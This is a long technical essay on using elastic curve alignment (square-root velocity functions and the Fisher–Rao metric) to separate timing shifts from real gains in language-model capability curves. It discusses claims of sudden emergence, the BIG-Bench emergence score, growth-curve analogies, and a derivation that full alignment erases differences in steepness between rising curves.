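# Timing shifts and real gains in AI capability curves: can elastic curve alignment test claims of sudden emergence?

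## Capability curves and what a claim of sudden emergence says

Companies that develop large language models usually build them in families of several models, from small to large, that share a design and much the same training. When every model in a family takes the same test, the scores can be plotted against model size to form a curve. Two families seldom produce the same curve. The question is then whether the second family got better at the task or only reached the same scores earlier, with less computation, and whether either family improved suddenly.

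Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Some hold that models acquire certain abilities at real thresholds, others that the thresholds come from how people score, average or plot the results. Elastic curve alignment, a technique from the branch of statistics that treats whole curves as data, looks as if it might help. It stretches and compresses the horizontal axis of one curve until that curve matches another as closely as possible, then separately measures how much the timing had to change and how much the curves still differ. No published work appears to apply it to language-model scores, so one has to derive its behavior there from the mathematics.

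*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that if an ability can appear after a small increase in scale or training, tests on smaller or half-trained models give little assurance about the final one. This matters for dangerous capabilities because a developer has time to prepare if tests show a hazardous skill improving slowly, but not if the skill improves steeply just after the last test.

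### What a capability curve plots

A capability curve plots scores on a task against a measure of scale or training progress. The horizontal axis, or scale axis, can show training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), the amount of training text, the number of training steps, or the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts the next piece of general text).

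Plotting scores against compute or against parameters often gives curves of similar shape, but the choice can change how model families compare. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, plotted scores mainly against training compute and got similar shapes with parameters, because most families of the time increased the two roughly in proportion. The ratio of compute to parameters can differ between families, however. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its Gopher model but took about as much compute to train. If both had scored the same on a test, a plot against parameters would show Chinchilla reaching that score earlier, at a quarter of the size, while a plot against compute would show almost no difference.

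The spacing of the horizontal axis affects the shape of a capability curve as much as the quantity plotted on it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives a much-cited example. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scores 1%, one with 13 billion scores 8%, and one with 175 billion scores 80%. On the usual logarithmic axis, where equal distances mean equal multiples, the score rises by about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters between the first two models and by about 64 between the last two, so the curve gets about three times steeper. On a linear axis, the same scores rise by 1 point per extra billion parameters at first and by 0.44 points afterwards, so the curve gets flatter.

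Most published capability curves follow a model family across sizes, with one finished training run per size. Each run depends partly on chance, because a random number called the seed sets its starting weights and the order of its data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, observe that scaling plots rarely include more than one seed per size, although the same task can look sudden or gradual depending on the seed. Researchers often use the same seed for all sizes, which suggests more continuity between the runs than there is. As Zhao and colleagues note, the starting weights that a seed produces in a small model have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a large one, so the points on a single-seed curve still come from separate runs.

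A curve can also follow a single model through its checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. The largest public collection with many seeds, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at the start and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step uses slightly over two million tokens (words or pieces of words), so the later checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these runs to find when a model learns to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came earlier, on average,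 in larger models.

### The definition of 2022

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They add that, on a plot, the score stays near random guessing up to a critical threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. Many of their cases come from BIG-Bench, a benchmark of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Scores on most of those tasks improved smoothly with model size, but on others they stayed near zero at first and then jumped. On the arithmetic task, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters).

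Berti and colleagues report that academic papers use this definition most. In the best-known critique, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo draw two properties from it. The first is sharpness, meaning that an ability seems to go instantly from absent to present. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could foresee the scale at which this happens. They attribute both mainly to the researcher's choice of scoring rule.

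Read strictly, the definition requires neither sharpness nor unpredictability. An ability that grows slowly and evenly from nothing is also absent in small models and present in large ones. Sharpness appears only in the description of the plot. Unpredictability is an inference: Wei and colleagues write that because the ability is missing in small models, one cannot predict it by extrapolating those models' performance. That holds for extrapolating the flat score itself, but leaves open whether some other measurement on the small models would have given warning. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, ask what "cannot be predicted" is supposed to mean here. They add that in the study of complex systems, emergence requires a new, simpler description that works at the larger scale, as fluid dynamics describes water without following each molecule, and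 does not require abruptness. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise treats "sudden and unpredictable with scale", the sense in dispute, as a newer use of the word.

### Four claims inside "sudden"

When someone calls an improvement sudden, they may mean any of four things:

- The curve has a jump, a true discontinuity at which the score skips the values in between.
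- The curve has a steep rise. It passes through every value, but its transition width, the length of scale axis over which most of the rise happens, is small.
- Nobody could have forecast the onset from smaller or earlier models.
- The onset falls at a fixed scale, the same point on the axis for every family or seed.

An invented example has four tasks and three model families. The scale axis is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so one unit means ten times as much compute. On every task, the score starts at 0 and ends at 80. Some tasks also have an early sign, a second measurement that always crosses a known threshold exactly one unit before the score begins to rise.

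| Task | How the score gets from 0 to 80 | Onset in the three families | Early sign | The one claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Skips straight to 80 | 21.4, 22.0, 22.7 | Yes | Jump |
| Spelling | Through every value, within 0.2 units | 21.4, 22.0, 22.7 | Yes | Steep rise |
| Rhyming | Evenly, over 2 units | 21.4, 22.0, 22.7 | No | Onset nobody could forecast |
| Counting | Evenly, over 2 units | 22.0, 22.0, 22.0 | Yes | Onset at a fixed scale |

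Evidence for one of these is therefore not evidence for the next, and the published evidence for the four is very uneven.

A finite set of tested models can't establish a jump. In the addition case, no model was tested between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the data are consistent with a discontinuity anywhere in that gap or a steady climb across it. The points do set an upper limit on the width of the rise from 8% to 80%, which takes up no more than 1.13 units of a logarithmic parameter axis. Checkpoints tighten the limit a great deal but don't remove it. When Baherwani and colleagues see a probability rise sharply between neighbouring checkpoints late in a run, the rise took at most 1,000 steps, and a smooth rise over 600 steps would look the same. Such plots can support, at most, a claim of a steep rise with its width and axis stated.

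Wei and colleagues describe an ability whose onset informed people failed to foresee. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell which sense a word has in a sentence. In their comparison, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a differently built model of similar size. Google's PaLM then beat guessing with the same general design, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than ten times GPT-3's compute. But a failed forecast can reflect the forecasting method as well as the ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later work by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on the task of interest (gave them extra training on it) and measured how far this moved the onset. They could then predict whether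 the ability would have appeared in models with up to four times more compute. A claim that an ability could not be forecast therefore needs to specify which measurements were used and how far ahead the forecast looked.

The claim that abilities emerge at a fixed scale has the least support, at least across model families. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before its arithmetic accuracy rose above near zero. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though PaLM had used less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and architectural differences as possible reasons. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only those with about 68 billion parameters or more. Another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and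 OpenAI used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred to much larger ones.

Zhao and colleagues say that advocates of emergence believe a specific scale unlocks an ability. Wei and colleagues state the opposite, that the scale at which an ability appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", though some of their phrasing, especially "critical threshold", can suggest otherwise. Whether that scale is fixed within one model family, under one training recipe, is a separate question, and answering it requires more than one seed.

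### The BIG-Bench emergence score

The BIG-Bench project proposed a number for how emergent a curve looks, and Schaeffer and colleagues used it to search the benchmark for candidates. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the scores of the tested models in order of scale. Then

$$
E = \frac{\operatorname{sign}\left(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i\right)\left(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i\right)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}
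$$

The numerator is the difference between the best and worst scores, and it is positive if the best score comes from the larger of the two models. The denominator is the size of a typical change in score between neighbouring points. A curve that stays flat and then jumps has a large total difference but small typical changes, so $E$ is high.

For example, if five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 2, 4, 7, 11 and 80, the steps between scores are 2, 3, 4 and 69. The squares of these steps are 4, 9, 16 and 4,761. Their median is 12.5, which has a square root of about 3.5. Dividing the total rise of 78 by this root gives an $E$ of about 22.

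Now suppose the developer trains two more models in the last gap and they score 30 and 58. The underlying curve has not changed, but the typical step is now much larger and $E$ falls to 5.7. If the developer instead leaves the gap as it was and adds three models among the small ones, scoring 3, 5 and 9, $E$ rises to 39. The score depends heavily on which model sizes are trained, and the interesting part of the curve often lies among the large models, which are expensive to add. $E$ also rises with the number of models, even when the curve is a perfectly straight line. On such a line, $n$ equally spaced points give $E = n - 1$, so forty models also score 39.

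A cut-off on this scale is hard to choose. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a curve as emergent only above 100, which on a test marked in percent requires a typical step of less than one point. Berti and colleagues find this too strict and propose that 20 to 100 might also qualify, but their own example of an evident leap, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, comes to only 8.5. Schaeffer and colleagues treated a high value as only suggesting emergence, and then checked cases that others had labelled by hand.

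$E$ also depends only on the order of the models along the scale axis, not on their positions, which matters for any method that retimes curves. Squeezing or stretching the axis, or replacing compute with parameters, leaves $E$ unchanged as long as the order stays the same. $E$ therefore cannot measure transition width or show whether a rise is steep in the sense defined above.

### Size and timing in growth curves

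Statisticians studying children's heights had to separate size from timing long before language models existed. At puberty a child's growth speeds up for a few years and then stops. *Tanner's tempo of growth in adolescence*, an article on the work of the growth researcher James Tanner, puts peak growth at around 10 centimetres a year in boys and 8 in girls. The peak can come as early as age 10 in a girl and as late as 17 in a boy, and on average boys reach it two years later than girls. *The estimation of pubertal growth spurt parameters*, which followed 123 Korean boys and 147 girls, found that the timing and magnitude of the spurt also vary considerably among children of the same sex.

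A twelve-year-old girl who is well past her growth spurt may be clearly taller than one who is just about to start hers. If both reach the same adult height by the same path, the gap at twelve was only a difference in timing, or phase. If the first girl is still taller when both have stopped growing, they also differ in amplitude, and no shift in timing can remove that difference. Comparing two model families at a single compute budget is like measuring the girls only at twelve, because it can't show whether the gap comes from timing, amplitude or both.

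The pace of the spurt is harder to classify. A child who gains 20 centimetres in two years has a much steeper height curve than one who takes four years to gain the same amount. Yet both children pass through the same heights, so stretching or compressing the time axis can turn either curve into the other.

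## How elastic alignment separates amplitude from phase

To separate timing from size, statisticians stretch and compress one curve's axis until it matches another curve, so they need a rule for what counts as a good match. Elastic alignment, the method in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric* (Srivastava, Wu and colleagues, 2011), compares the curves' slopes. This replaced the more obvious rule of minimizing the vertical gaps between the curves, which has serious faults.

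### Why matching heights fails

Take two curves $f_1$ and $f_2$ over an axis that runs from 0 to 1, and a warp $\gamma$, a strictly increasing map of that axis onto itself. The warped curve $f_2(\gamma(t))$ passes through the same values as $f_2$, in the same order, but at different places. The obvious rule picks the warp that minimises

$$
\int_0^1 \big(f_1(t) - f_2(\gamma(t))\big)^2\,dt .
$$

Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*, aligned a bell-shaped peak with a rescaled copy of it by minimising the squared error. Both peaks were at the same place, so the correct alignment would have left the axis unchanged. Instead, the minimisation cut the squared error from 0.500 to 0.024 by distorting one of the curves, with a narrow spike where the heights differed, an effect they call pinching.

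Suppose curve A rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at the middle of the axis and then falls in a straight line back to 0, and curve B does the same with a height of 2. Without warping, the squared error is 0.333. Warping can reduce it to 0.003 by making B follow A up to a height of 0.99, rise to 2 and return to 0.99 within a hundredth of the axis, and then follow A down. A narrower spike would bring the error as close to zero as one likes. B is still twice as tall as A, but the tall part takes up so little of the axis that it hardly affects the integral.

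Warping A to match B works much less well, because warping cannot raise A above 1. At best, A can stay near its maximum while B is higher, which leaves an error of 0.167. The measured difference between A and B therefore depends on which curve is warped. *Principal Nested Spheres for Time Warped Functional Data Analysis* (Lu and Marron, 2013) shows the same asymmetry with two functions that each have a single step. Both directions give a reasonable-looking alignment, but they leave different areas between the curves.

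Patching the rule doesn't help much. Srivastava and colleagues point out that warping both curves makes the problem degenerate. With the triangles, one could squeeze away the region where they differ and get an error near zero. Adding the two one-way errors gives a symmetric number but not a proper distance. Penalizing extreme warps reduces pinching, but Gertheiss, Rügamer and colleagues (2023) write in *Functional Data Analysis* that this solves only part of the problem. Marron and colleagues note that squared error works fine if the warp can only slide a curve sideways, since sliding can't squeeze anything.

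The underlying problem is that squared vertical error changes when the same warp acts on both curves. Compressing the stretch where they disagree makes them seem more alike, even though their relation to each other hasn't changed. A usable measure has to be invariant, meaning that the distance between two curves stays the same when one warp retimes both.

### Warps and the square-root velocity function

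The allowed warps are the smooth maps $\gamma$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ with $\gamma(0)=0$, $\gamma(1)=1$ and a smooth inverse. They keep both ends of the axis fixed and never run backwards. Composing two warps gives another warp, and the inverse of a warp is also a warp, so they form a group. The argument below relies on this group structure.

The direction of a warp is easy to get wrong. If $\gamma(0.5)=0.25$, the warped curve has the same value at 0.5 as the original has at 0.25, so a peak at 0.25 moves right to 0.5.

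Srivastava and colleagues replace each curve with its square-root velocity function, or SRVF:

$$
q(t) = \frac{f'(t)}{\sqrt{|f'(t)|}}, \qquad q(t)=0 \text{ where } f'(t)=0 .
$$

This is the square root of the slope's size, with the slope's sign. Where the curve climbs at a rate of 9, $q$ is 3, and where it falls at a rate of 4, $q$ is −2. Since $q|q|$ equals the slope, one can recover the curve by adding up the slopes again:

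$$
f(t) = f(0) + \int_0^t q(s)\,|q(s)|\,ds .
$$

The SRVF loses only the starting height $f(0)$. If one model family scores exactly ten points more than another at every scale, their SRVFs are identical. An analyst therefore has to record the starting height separately. *Generative Models for Functional Data using Phase and Amplitude Separation* (Tucker, Wu and Srivastava, 2012) does this by storing $f(0)$ alongside $q$.

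The square root earns its place when a warp acts on the curve. By the chain rule, the slope of $f(\gamma(t))$ is $f'(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)$, so the SRVF of the warped curve is

$$
(q,\gamma)(t) = q(\gamma(t))\,\sqrt{\gamma'(t)} .
$$

Now warp two curves by the same $\gamma$ and compare their SRVFs. The two square roots multiply to give $\gamma'(t)$, which is just what a change of variable $s=\gamma(t)$ needs:

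$$
\int_0^1 \big(q_1(\gamma(t)) - q_2(\gamma(t))\big)^2\,\gamma'(t)\,dt
= \int_0^1 \big(q_1(s)-q_2(s)\big)^2\,ds .
$$

The distance hasn't changed. The same calculation on the heights has no factor $\gamma'(t)$, so the change of variable gives a different integral.

A warp therefore also can't change the total size of an SRVF, $\int q^2$, which equals $\int |f'|$, the total rise and fall along the curve. A spike that goes up by 1 and down by 1 contributes 2, however narrow it is, so a warp can't hide the spike by squeezing it. For triangles A and B, the squared SRVF distance is 0.343 without warping. The pinching warp described above cut the squared vertical error from 0.333 to 0.003, but it raises the squared SRVF distance to 1.64.

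The geometry behind this is older. In 1945 the statistician C. R. Rao introduced a metric, now called the Fisher–Rao metric, for comparing probability distributions. Srivastava and colleagues use an extended form that also covers curves that fall. It measures the squared size of a small change $v$ to a curve $f$ as

$$
\frac14\int_0^1 \frac{v'(t)^2}{|f'(t)|}\,dt .
$$

Distances under this metric are hard to compute directly, but they equal ordinary distances between SRVFs. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof by Čencov that no other Riemannian metric (roughly, a distance built up from the sizes of small changes) is unaffected by warping. The metric's formula divides by the slope $f'$, so a given wobble counts for more where the curve is nearly flat. This matters for capability curves, because they are flattest where the models are still close to guessing and small ups and downs are mostly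 chance.

### Amplitude distance and phase distance

All the curves that one can make by warping $f$ form a class. They share a shape and differ only in timing. Elastic alignment defines the amplitude distance between two curves as the smallest SRVF distance between their classes:

$$
d_a(f_1,f_2) = \inf_{\gamma}\,\big\|\,q_1 - (q_2,\gamma)\,\big\| ,
$$

where $\|q\|$ means $\sqrt{\int q^2}$ and the infimum is the lowest value that the warps can reach or approach.

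Invariance is what makes this a distance. If $\gamma$ is the best warp of $f_2$ towards $f_1$, applying its inverse to both sides shows that warping $f_1$ towards $f_2$ leaves exactly the same gap, so the measure is symmetric. For the triangle inequality, take a third curve $f_3$ and a warp $\beta$ that brings it towards $f_2$. Applying $\beta$ and then $\gamma$, written $\beta\circ\gamma$, brings $f_3$ towards $f_1$, and

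$$
\|q_1 - (q_3,\beta\circ\gamma)\| \le \|q_1-(q_2,\gamma)\| + \|(q_2,\gamma) - (q_3,\beta\circ\gamma)\| .
$$

The last term equals $\|q_2-(q_3,\beta)\|$ by invariance, so the distance from $f_1$ to $f_3$ is at most the sum of the distances from $f_1$ to $f_2$ and from $f_2$ to $f_3$. Squared vertical error does not guarantee this, because its last term would change with $\gamma$.

A distance should also be zero only between things that count as the same, but under this definition two different classes can lie at distance zero. Chabassier, Olivier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* that this happens because a sequence of ordinary warps can approach a limit that is no longer an ordinary warp, such as one that pauses. A small repair, which Srivastava and colleagues also make, is to count those limits as part of the class.

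The second number describes the warp itself. Write $\psi(t)=\sqrt{\gamma'(t)}$. Since $\int\psi^2 = \gamma(1)-\gamma(0) = 1$, every warp becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1 (with infinitely many dimensions, but the geometry works as usual). The warp that leaves the axis unchanged has slope 1 everywhere, so it becomes the constant function 1. The phase distance is the angle between the two points:

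$$
d_p(\gamma) = \arccos\int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)}\,dt .
$$

Here are both distances for the triangular peak A, which has height 1 and stands at 0.5, and three other triangular peaks.

| Compared with A | Height | Position | Amplitude distance | Phase distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.586 | 0° |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 15° |
| D | 2 | 0.25 | 0.586 | 15° |

The warp that brings C's peak to the middle has slope 0.5 over the first half of the axis and 1.5 over the second. The integral is $0.5\,(\sqrt{0.5}+\sqrt{1.5}) \approx 0.966$, the cosine of 15°. D needs the same warp, because making a curve taller by a constant factor doesn't change which warp fits it best.

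The method separates the two kinds of difference perfectly on such clean examples, but on real curves that keep rising, alignment can also absorb the shape of the rise.

The phase distance doesn't measure which way features moved or how far. A warp and its inverse give the same angle, so finding out which of two curves 15° apart came first requires looking at the warp itself. A warp that alternates between slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 every hundredth of the axis moves no point by more than 0.005, yet its phase distance is also 15°. Matching small random wobbles can therefore produce as large an angle as moving a peak across a quarter of the axis.

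The two distances also have different units. Amplitude distance grows with the square root of the scores, so switching from fractions to percentages multiplies it by ten but doesn't change phase distance, which is an angle. Adding the distances or reporting "70% phase" therefore requires a further convention. Tucker and colleagues instead report variances computed on the curves themselves. For 39 simulated single-peaked curves with a total variance of 4.33, they found an amplitude variance of 0.004 and a phase variance of 4.65. These add up to more than the total, so they aren't shares of it.

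### Finding the best warp for a pair

To compute the amplitude distance, a program has to search through all warps. Programs usually do this with dynamic programming, which Marron and colleagues trace to work on speech recognition in 1978. The method uses a square grid with the axis of $f_1$ along the bottom and the axis of $f_2$ up the side. A warp is a path of straight segments that climbs from the bottom left corner to the top right.

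1. Each segment has a cost, the squared difference between $q_1$ and the warped $q_2$ summed along it.
2. The program works through the grid from the bottom left. At each grid point, it looks at the earlier points from which a segment may arrive, adds that segment's cost to the lowest cost of reaching the earlier point, and keeps the smallest total.
3. At the top right corner, the smallest total is the squared distance, and tracing the choices backwards gives the warp.

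With 100 grid lines each way, the program visits 10,000 points instead of trying an enormous number of paths. Tucker and colleagues note that the result is exact for the chosen grid. A finer grid may still give a better warp.

A best warp does not always exist. *Optimal Reparametrisations in the Square Root Velocity Framework* (2015) constructs two curves, both of limited steepness, for which no pair of warps achieves the minimum. Capability curves are an easier case because they consist of a finite number of measured points, and joining the points with straight lines makes the curve piecewise linear. According to *Intrinsic Riemannian metrics on spaces of curves* (2020), an optimal pair always exists if at least one curve is piecewise linear, provided the warps may pause. *Precise Matching of PL Curves in R^N* (2015) gives an algorithm that finds the exact match when both curves are piecewise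 linear. No alignment algorithm can determine how the real curve behaves between the measured points.

### Building a template

With more than two curves, the method aligns each one to a template, which is an average curve. The ordinary point-by-point average is a poor choice. Chabassier and colleagues give a medical example in which every simulated patient loses weight sharply and soon regains it, but each at a different time. The point-by-point average is a long, shallow plateau that resembles no patient's curve. Averaging can distort capability curves in the same way if their steep rises happen at different scales.

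Srivastava and colleagues therefore average the classes instead of the curves. They look for the class whose squared amplitude distances to all the observed curves have the smallest sum, which mathematicians call a Karcher mean. The algorithm goes like this:

1. Compute all the SRVFs, and start with the one closest to their plain average.
2. Align every SRVF to the current template by dynamic programming.
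3. Average the aligned SRVFs to get a new template.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the template hardly changes.

The sum of squared distances never increases from one round to the next, so the procedure converges. It may converge to a local minimum, however, and Srivastava and colleagues don't claim that it finds the global one.

The template now has a shape but no definite timing, because any warped version of it fits equally well. The method picks the version for which the warps that align the curves to it average to the identity, the warp that leaves the axis unchanged. To find this centred version, it averages the current warps as points on the sphere and applies the inverse of that average to the template. It then aligns every curve to the centred template and returns the template, one warp per curve and the aligned curves.

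Because of the centring rule, phase is relative to the sample. Suppose two curves have triangular peaks of equal height at 0.25 and 0.75. The centred template peaks at 0.50, and each curve is 15° away from it. Adding a third curve that peaks at 0.75 moves the template's peak to 0.59 and raises the first curve's phase distance to 20°, although that curve hasn't changed. Similarly, adding a late model family to an analysis would make all the families already in it appear somewhat earlier. Phase is therefore meaningful only as a difference between families in the same analysis.

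Averaging SRVFs means averaging square roots, so two otherwise identical peaks with heights of 1 and 4 give a template with a height of 2.25, not 2.5. Averaging the aligned curves themselves gives 2.5. Chabassier and colleagues also stress that the difference between two groups' elastic averages is generally not the elastic average of the individual differences. Someone comparing old and new versions of several model families would have to choose between these two quantities in advance.

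### Simulated curves and the Berkeley children

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on curves whose timing they had distorted. Each of the 21 curves had two bell-shaped peaks, at −1.5 and 1.5 on an axis from −3 to 3, with heights that varied randomly around 1 (standard deviation 0.25). Warping each curve by a different amount spread the left peaks from roughly −2.0 to −0.9 and the right peaks from roughly 0.9 to 2.0. Alignment returned the peaks to −1.5 and 1.5, leaving only the differences in height.

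The control set is more informative about false findings. It contained curves made in the same way but never warped, so the method should have left them unchanged. The estimated warps were close to the identity, and the average curve was practically the same before and after alignment. The exception was the valley between the peaks. Its lowest point shifts slightly when one peak is taller than the other, and the method aligned these low points, so it counted a small part of the simulated amplitude variation as phase. These curves had clear landmarks and no measurement noise, which made them an easy test of whether the method produces false timing differences.

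For real data, the team used the Berkeley growth study, with 54 girls and 39 boys. They aligned growth velocity, in centimetres per year, which peaks at each growth spurt, whereas height only rises. An SRVF is built from the slope of its curve, so the alignment worked with the children's acceleration. Before alignment, the spurts came at different ages and partly cancelled out in the average. Afterwards, the girls' average had distinct spurts at ages 3 to 4 and 10 to 12, and the boys' had spurts at 3 to 5, 6 to 7 and 13 to 14.

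This result is not evidence that the method can separate timing from size in height curves, or in capability curves that rise from near zero to near 100%. The closest equivalent would be to align the slopes of capability curves, which requires enough closely spaced models or checkpoints to estimate a slope.

Marron and colleagues have reservations about elastic alignment even for growth velocity, although Srivastava is one of them. In some girls, growth speeds up and slows down more than once before puberty. A spurt that looks late may have followed two or more smaller ones, in which case the girls' curves differ in shape and not just in timing. Marron and colleagues write that "too much peak alignment can be a distraction" with growth data. They consider the elastic method the most effective they have seen for problems like chemical spectra, where the whole aim is to match peaks. They think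 the line between amplitude and phase depends on the application.

Tightly bunched curves after alignment don't prove that the alignment was right. Srivastava and colleagues compared five methods on a score that divides the spread after alignment by the spread before it, so a lower score is meant to indicate better alignment. On the boys' growth data, a competing method scored 0.45 and theirs scored 0.64, yet they judged their own alignment to be visibly better. That judgement comes from the method's inventors, but later work supports the general point. Akeweje and Zhang (2026) found in *ShapeNet* that matching raw heights bunched the curves more tightly than any other method they tried on one simulated dataset, and they attribute this to pinching.

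### The consistency theorem

The 2011 paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the method recovers the truth as the number of curves grows. The model is

$$
f_i(t) = c_i\, g(\gamma_i(t)) + e_i .
$$

There is one underlying curve $g$. Each observed curve is a copy of $g$ that has its own warp $\gamma_i$, its own positive scale factor $c_i$ and its own vertical shift $e_i$. The theorem needs these conditions:

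- Each $c_i$ and each $e_i$ is a single number for the whole curve.
- The slope of $g$ is zero only on a set of total length zero, so $g$ has no flat stretches.
- The inverse warps average out to the identity in the population from which the curves come.

Then, as the number of curves goes to infinity, the average of the aligned curves approaches $E(c)\,g + E(e)$, where $E$ is the population average. If $E(c)$ and $E(e)$ are known, one can solve for $g$.

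The proof uses the earlier properties that taking slopes removes vertical shifts and that a scale factor multiplies the SRVF by $\sqrt{c_i}$, which doesn't affect which warp is best. The average class is therefore the class of $g$, up to a scale factor. Without flat stretches, the best warp for each curve is unique and exactly undoes $\gamma_i$, apart from a warp that all the curves share. The centring rule then removes that shared warp. In a demonstration, Srivastava and colleagues recovered a reasonable estimate of a sine wave from 50 randomly warped, rescaled and shifted copies. The error shrank as they used more copies.

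Capability curves violate most of these conditions. The term $e_i$ is constant along each curve, not random noise at each point, so the theorem doesn't cover point-to-point error. Test scores have a lot of this error. On a test of 100 independent questions, a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Flat stretches are also common, as in GPT-3's arithmetic scores. Retiming a flat stretch doesn't change the curve, so the data can't determine the warp there, but whatever warp the program returns still counts towards the phase distance.

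The assumption of a single $g$ matters even more for the dispute about emergence. The theorem assumes that all the curves share one shape and recovers that shape, but it doesn't test the assumption. If half the model families improved gradually and half in a jump, the algorithm would still return a template and a set of warps, but the theorem would not apply to them. Separately, a vertical difference and a horizontal one can sometimes describe the same data equally well.

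### What newer versions can do

Chabassier and colleagues (2026) relax some of these limits. In the 2011 framework, the elastic average summarizes the observed curves. They define it for a whole population and prove that it exists and is unique under four geometric assumptions, which gives researchers a definite quantity to estimate from a sample. In weight records from people who had started a GLP-1 drug, their estimates showed a rebound that the ordinary average had smoothed out.

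Neural networks have mainly made it possible to combine alignment with other tasks. *NeuralFLoC* (Xiong, Jiang and Zeng, 2026) sorts curves into groups while aligning them and uses a separate template for each group, so the curves no longer all have to share one shape. The user can set the number of groups or let the method estimate it from how well the curves align. The estimate was correct on four of five datasets and too high on the other, with three groups instead of two. *Functional Autoencoders for Amplitude-Phase Representation Learning* (2026) describes a network that learns one compact code for a curve's shape and another for its timing, instead of aligning the curves beforehand.

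Xiong and colleagues tested their method on a set of hand-gesture recordings with almost no phase variation, and it assigned 99.3% of the curves to the correct one of two groups. When they replaced its smooth warps with those of an earlier alignment network, accuracy fell to 55.2%, barely better than guessing. They attribute the drop partly to over-warping, because the replacement network stretched and squeezed curves that needed almost no alignment.

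Akeweje and Zhang speed up alignment by describing each warp with a small set of parameters and fitting many warps at once on a graphics processor. Their fastest version took 2.3 seconds for 1,000 curves and only 2.6 for 10,000, though a more accurate version needed 28 seconds for the larger set. Aligning a dozen model families hardly requires this speed, but it would help with repeating an analysis thousands of times on resampled scores.

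Both methods can perform worse on abrupt changes. Akeweje and Zhang report that a single smooth warp can align sharp features poorly when they lie close together, and Xiong and colleagues say that performance can degrade on curves with sharp discontinuities.

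## Why full alignment erases the shape of a rising curve

Capability curves mostly rise, and the amplitude distance between two curves that never fall depends only on each curve's total rise. If one model family gains 80 points gradually over the whole scale axis and another gains the same 80 points within a hundredth of it, their amplitude distance is zero. Full elastic alignment, which allows every warp, counts the whole difference in steepness as phase.

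### The distance between two rising curves

Take two curves $f_1$ and $f_2$ that never fall, with total rises $R_1$ and $R_2$. Their SRVFs are the square roots of their slopes, so they are never negative, and $\int q_1^2 = R_1$ and $\int q_2^2 = R_2$. A warp doesn't change the total rise. Expanding the square therefore gives, for every warp $\gamma$,

$$
\|q_1-(q_2,\gamma)\|^2 = R_1 + R_2 - 2\int_0^1 q_1(t)\,(q_2,\gamma)(t)\,dt .
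$$

Only the last integral depends on the warp. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a product of two functions is at most the product of their sizes, here $\sqrt{R_1}\sqrt{R_2}$. So no warp can bring the squared distance below

$$
R_1+R_2-2\sqrt{R_1R_2} = \big(\sqrt{R_1}-\sqrt{R_2}\big)^2 .
$$

A warp $\gamma$ reaches this bound if the warped $f_2$ has completed the same fraction of its rise as $f_1$ at every point of the axis. Such a warp always exists when neither curve has flat stretches. For example, if $f_1$ has completed 30% of its rise at 0.4 and $f_2$ has completed 30% of its rise at 0.7, then $\gamma(0.4)=0.7$, and $\gamma$ matches every other fraction in the same way.

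Flat stretches need one more step. Replace a small share $\varepsilon$ of each curve's rise with a straight line across the whole axis, which tilts the flat parts slightly. This moves the SRVF of a curve with total rise $R$ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon R}$, which one can make as small as one likes. The bound therefore holds as an infimum for all rising curves:

$$
d_a(f_1,f_2) = \big|\sqrt{R_1}-\sqrt{R_2}\big| .
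$$

A family that gains 81 points and one that gains 64 are at distance $\sqrt{81}-\sqrt{64}=9-8=1$, whatever path each one takes. If both gain 81 points, the distance is zero.

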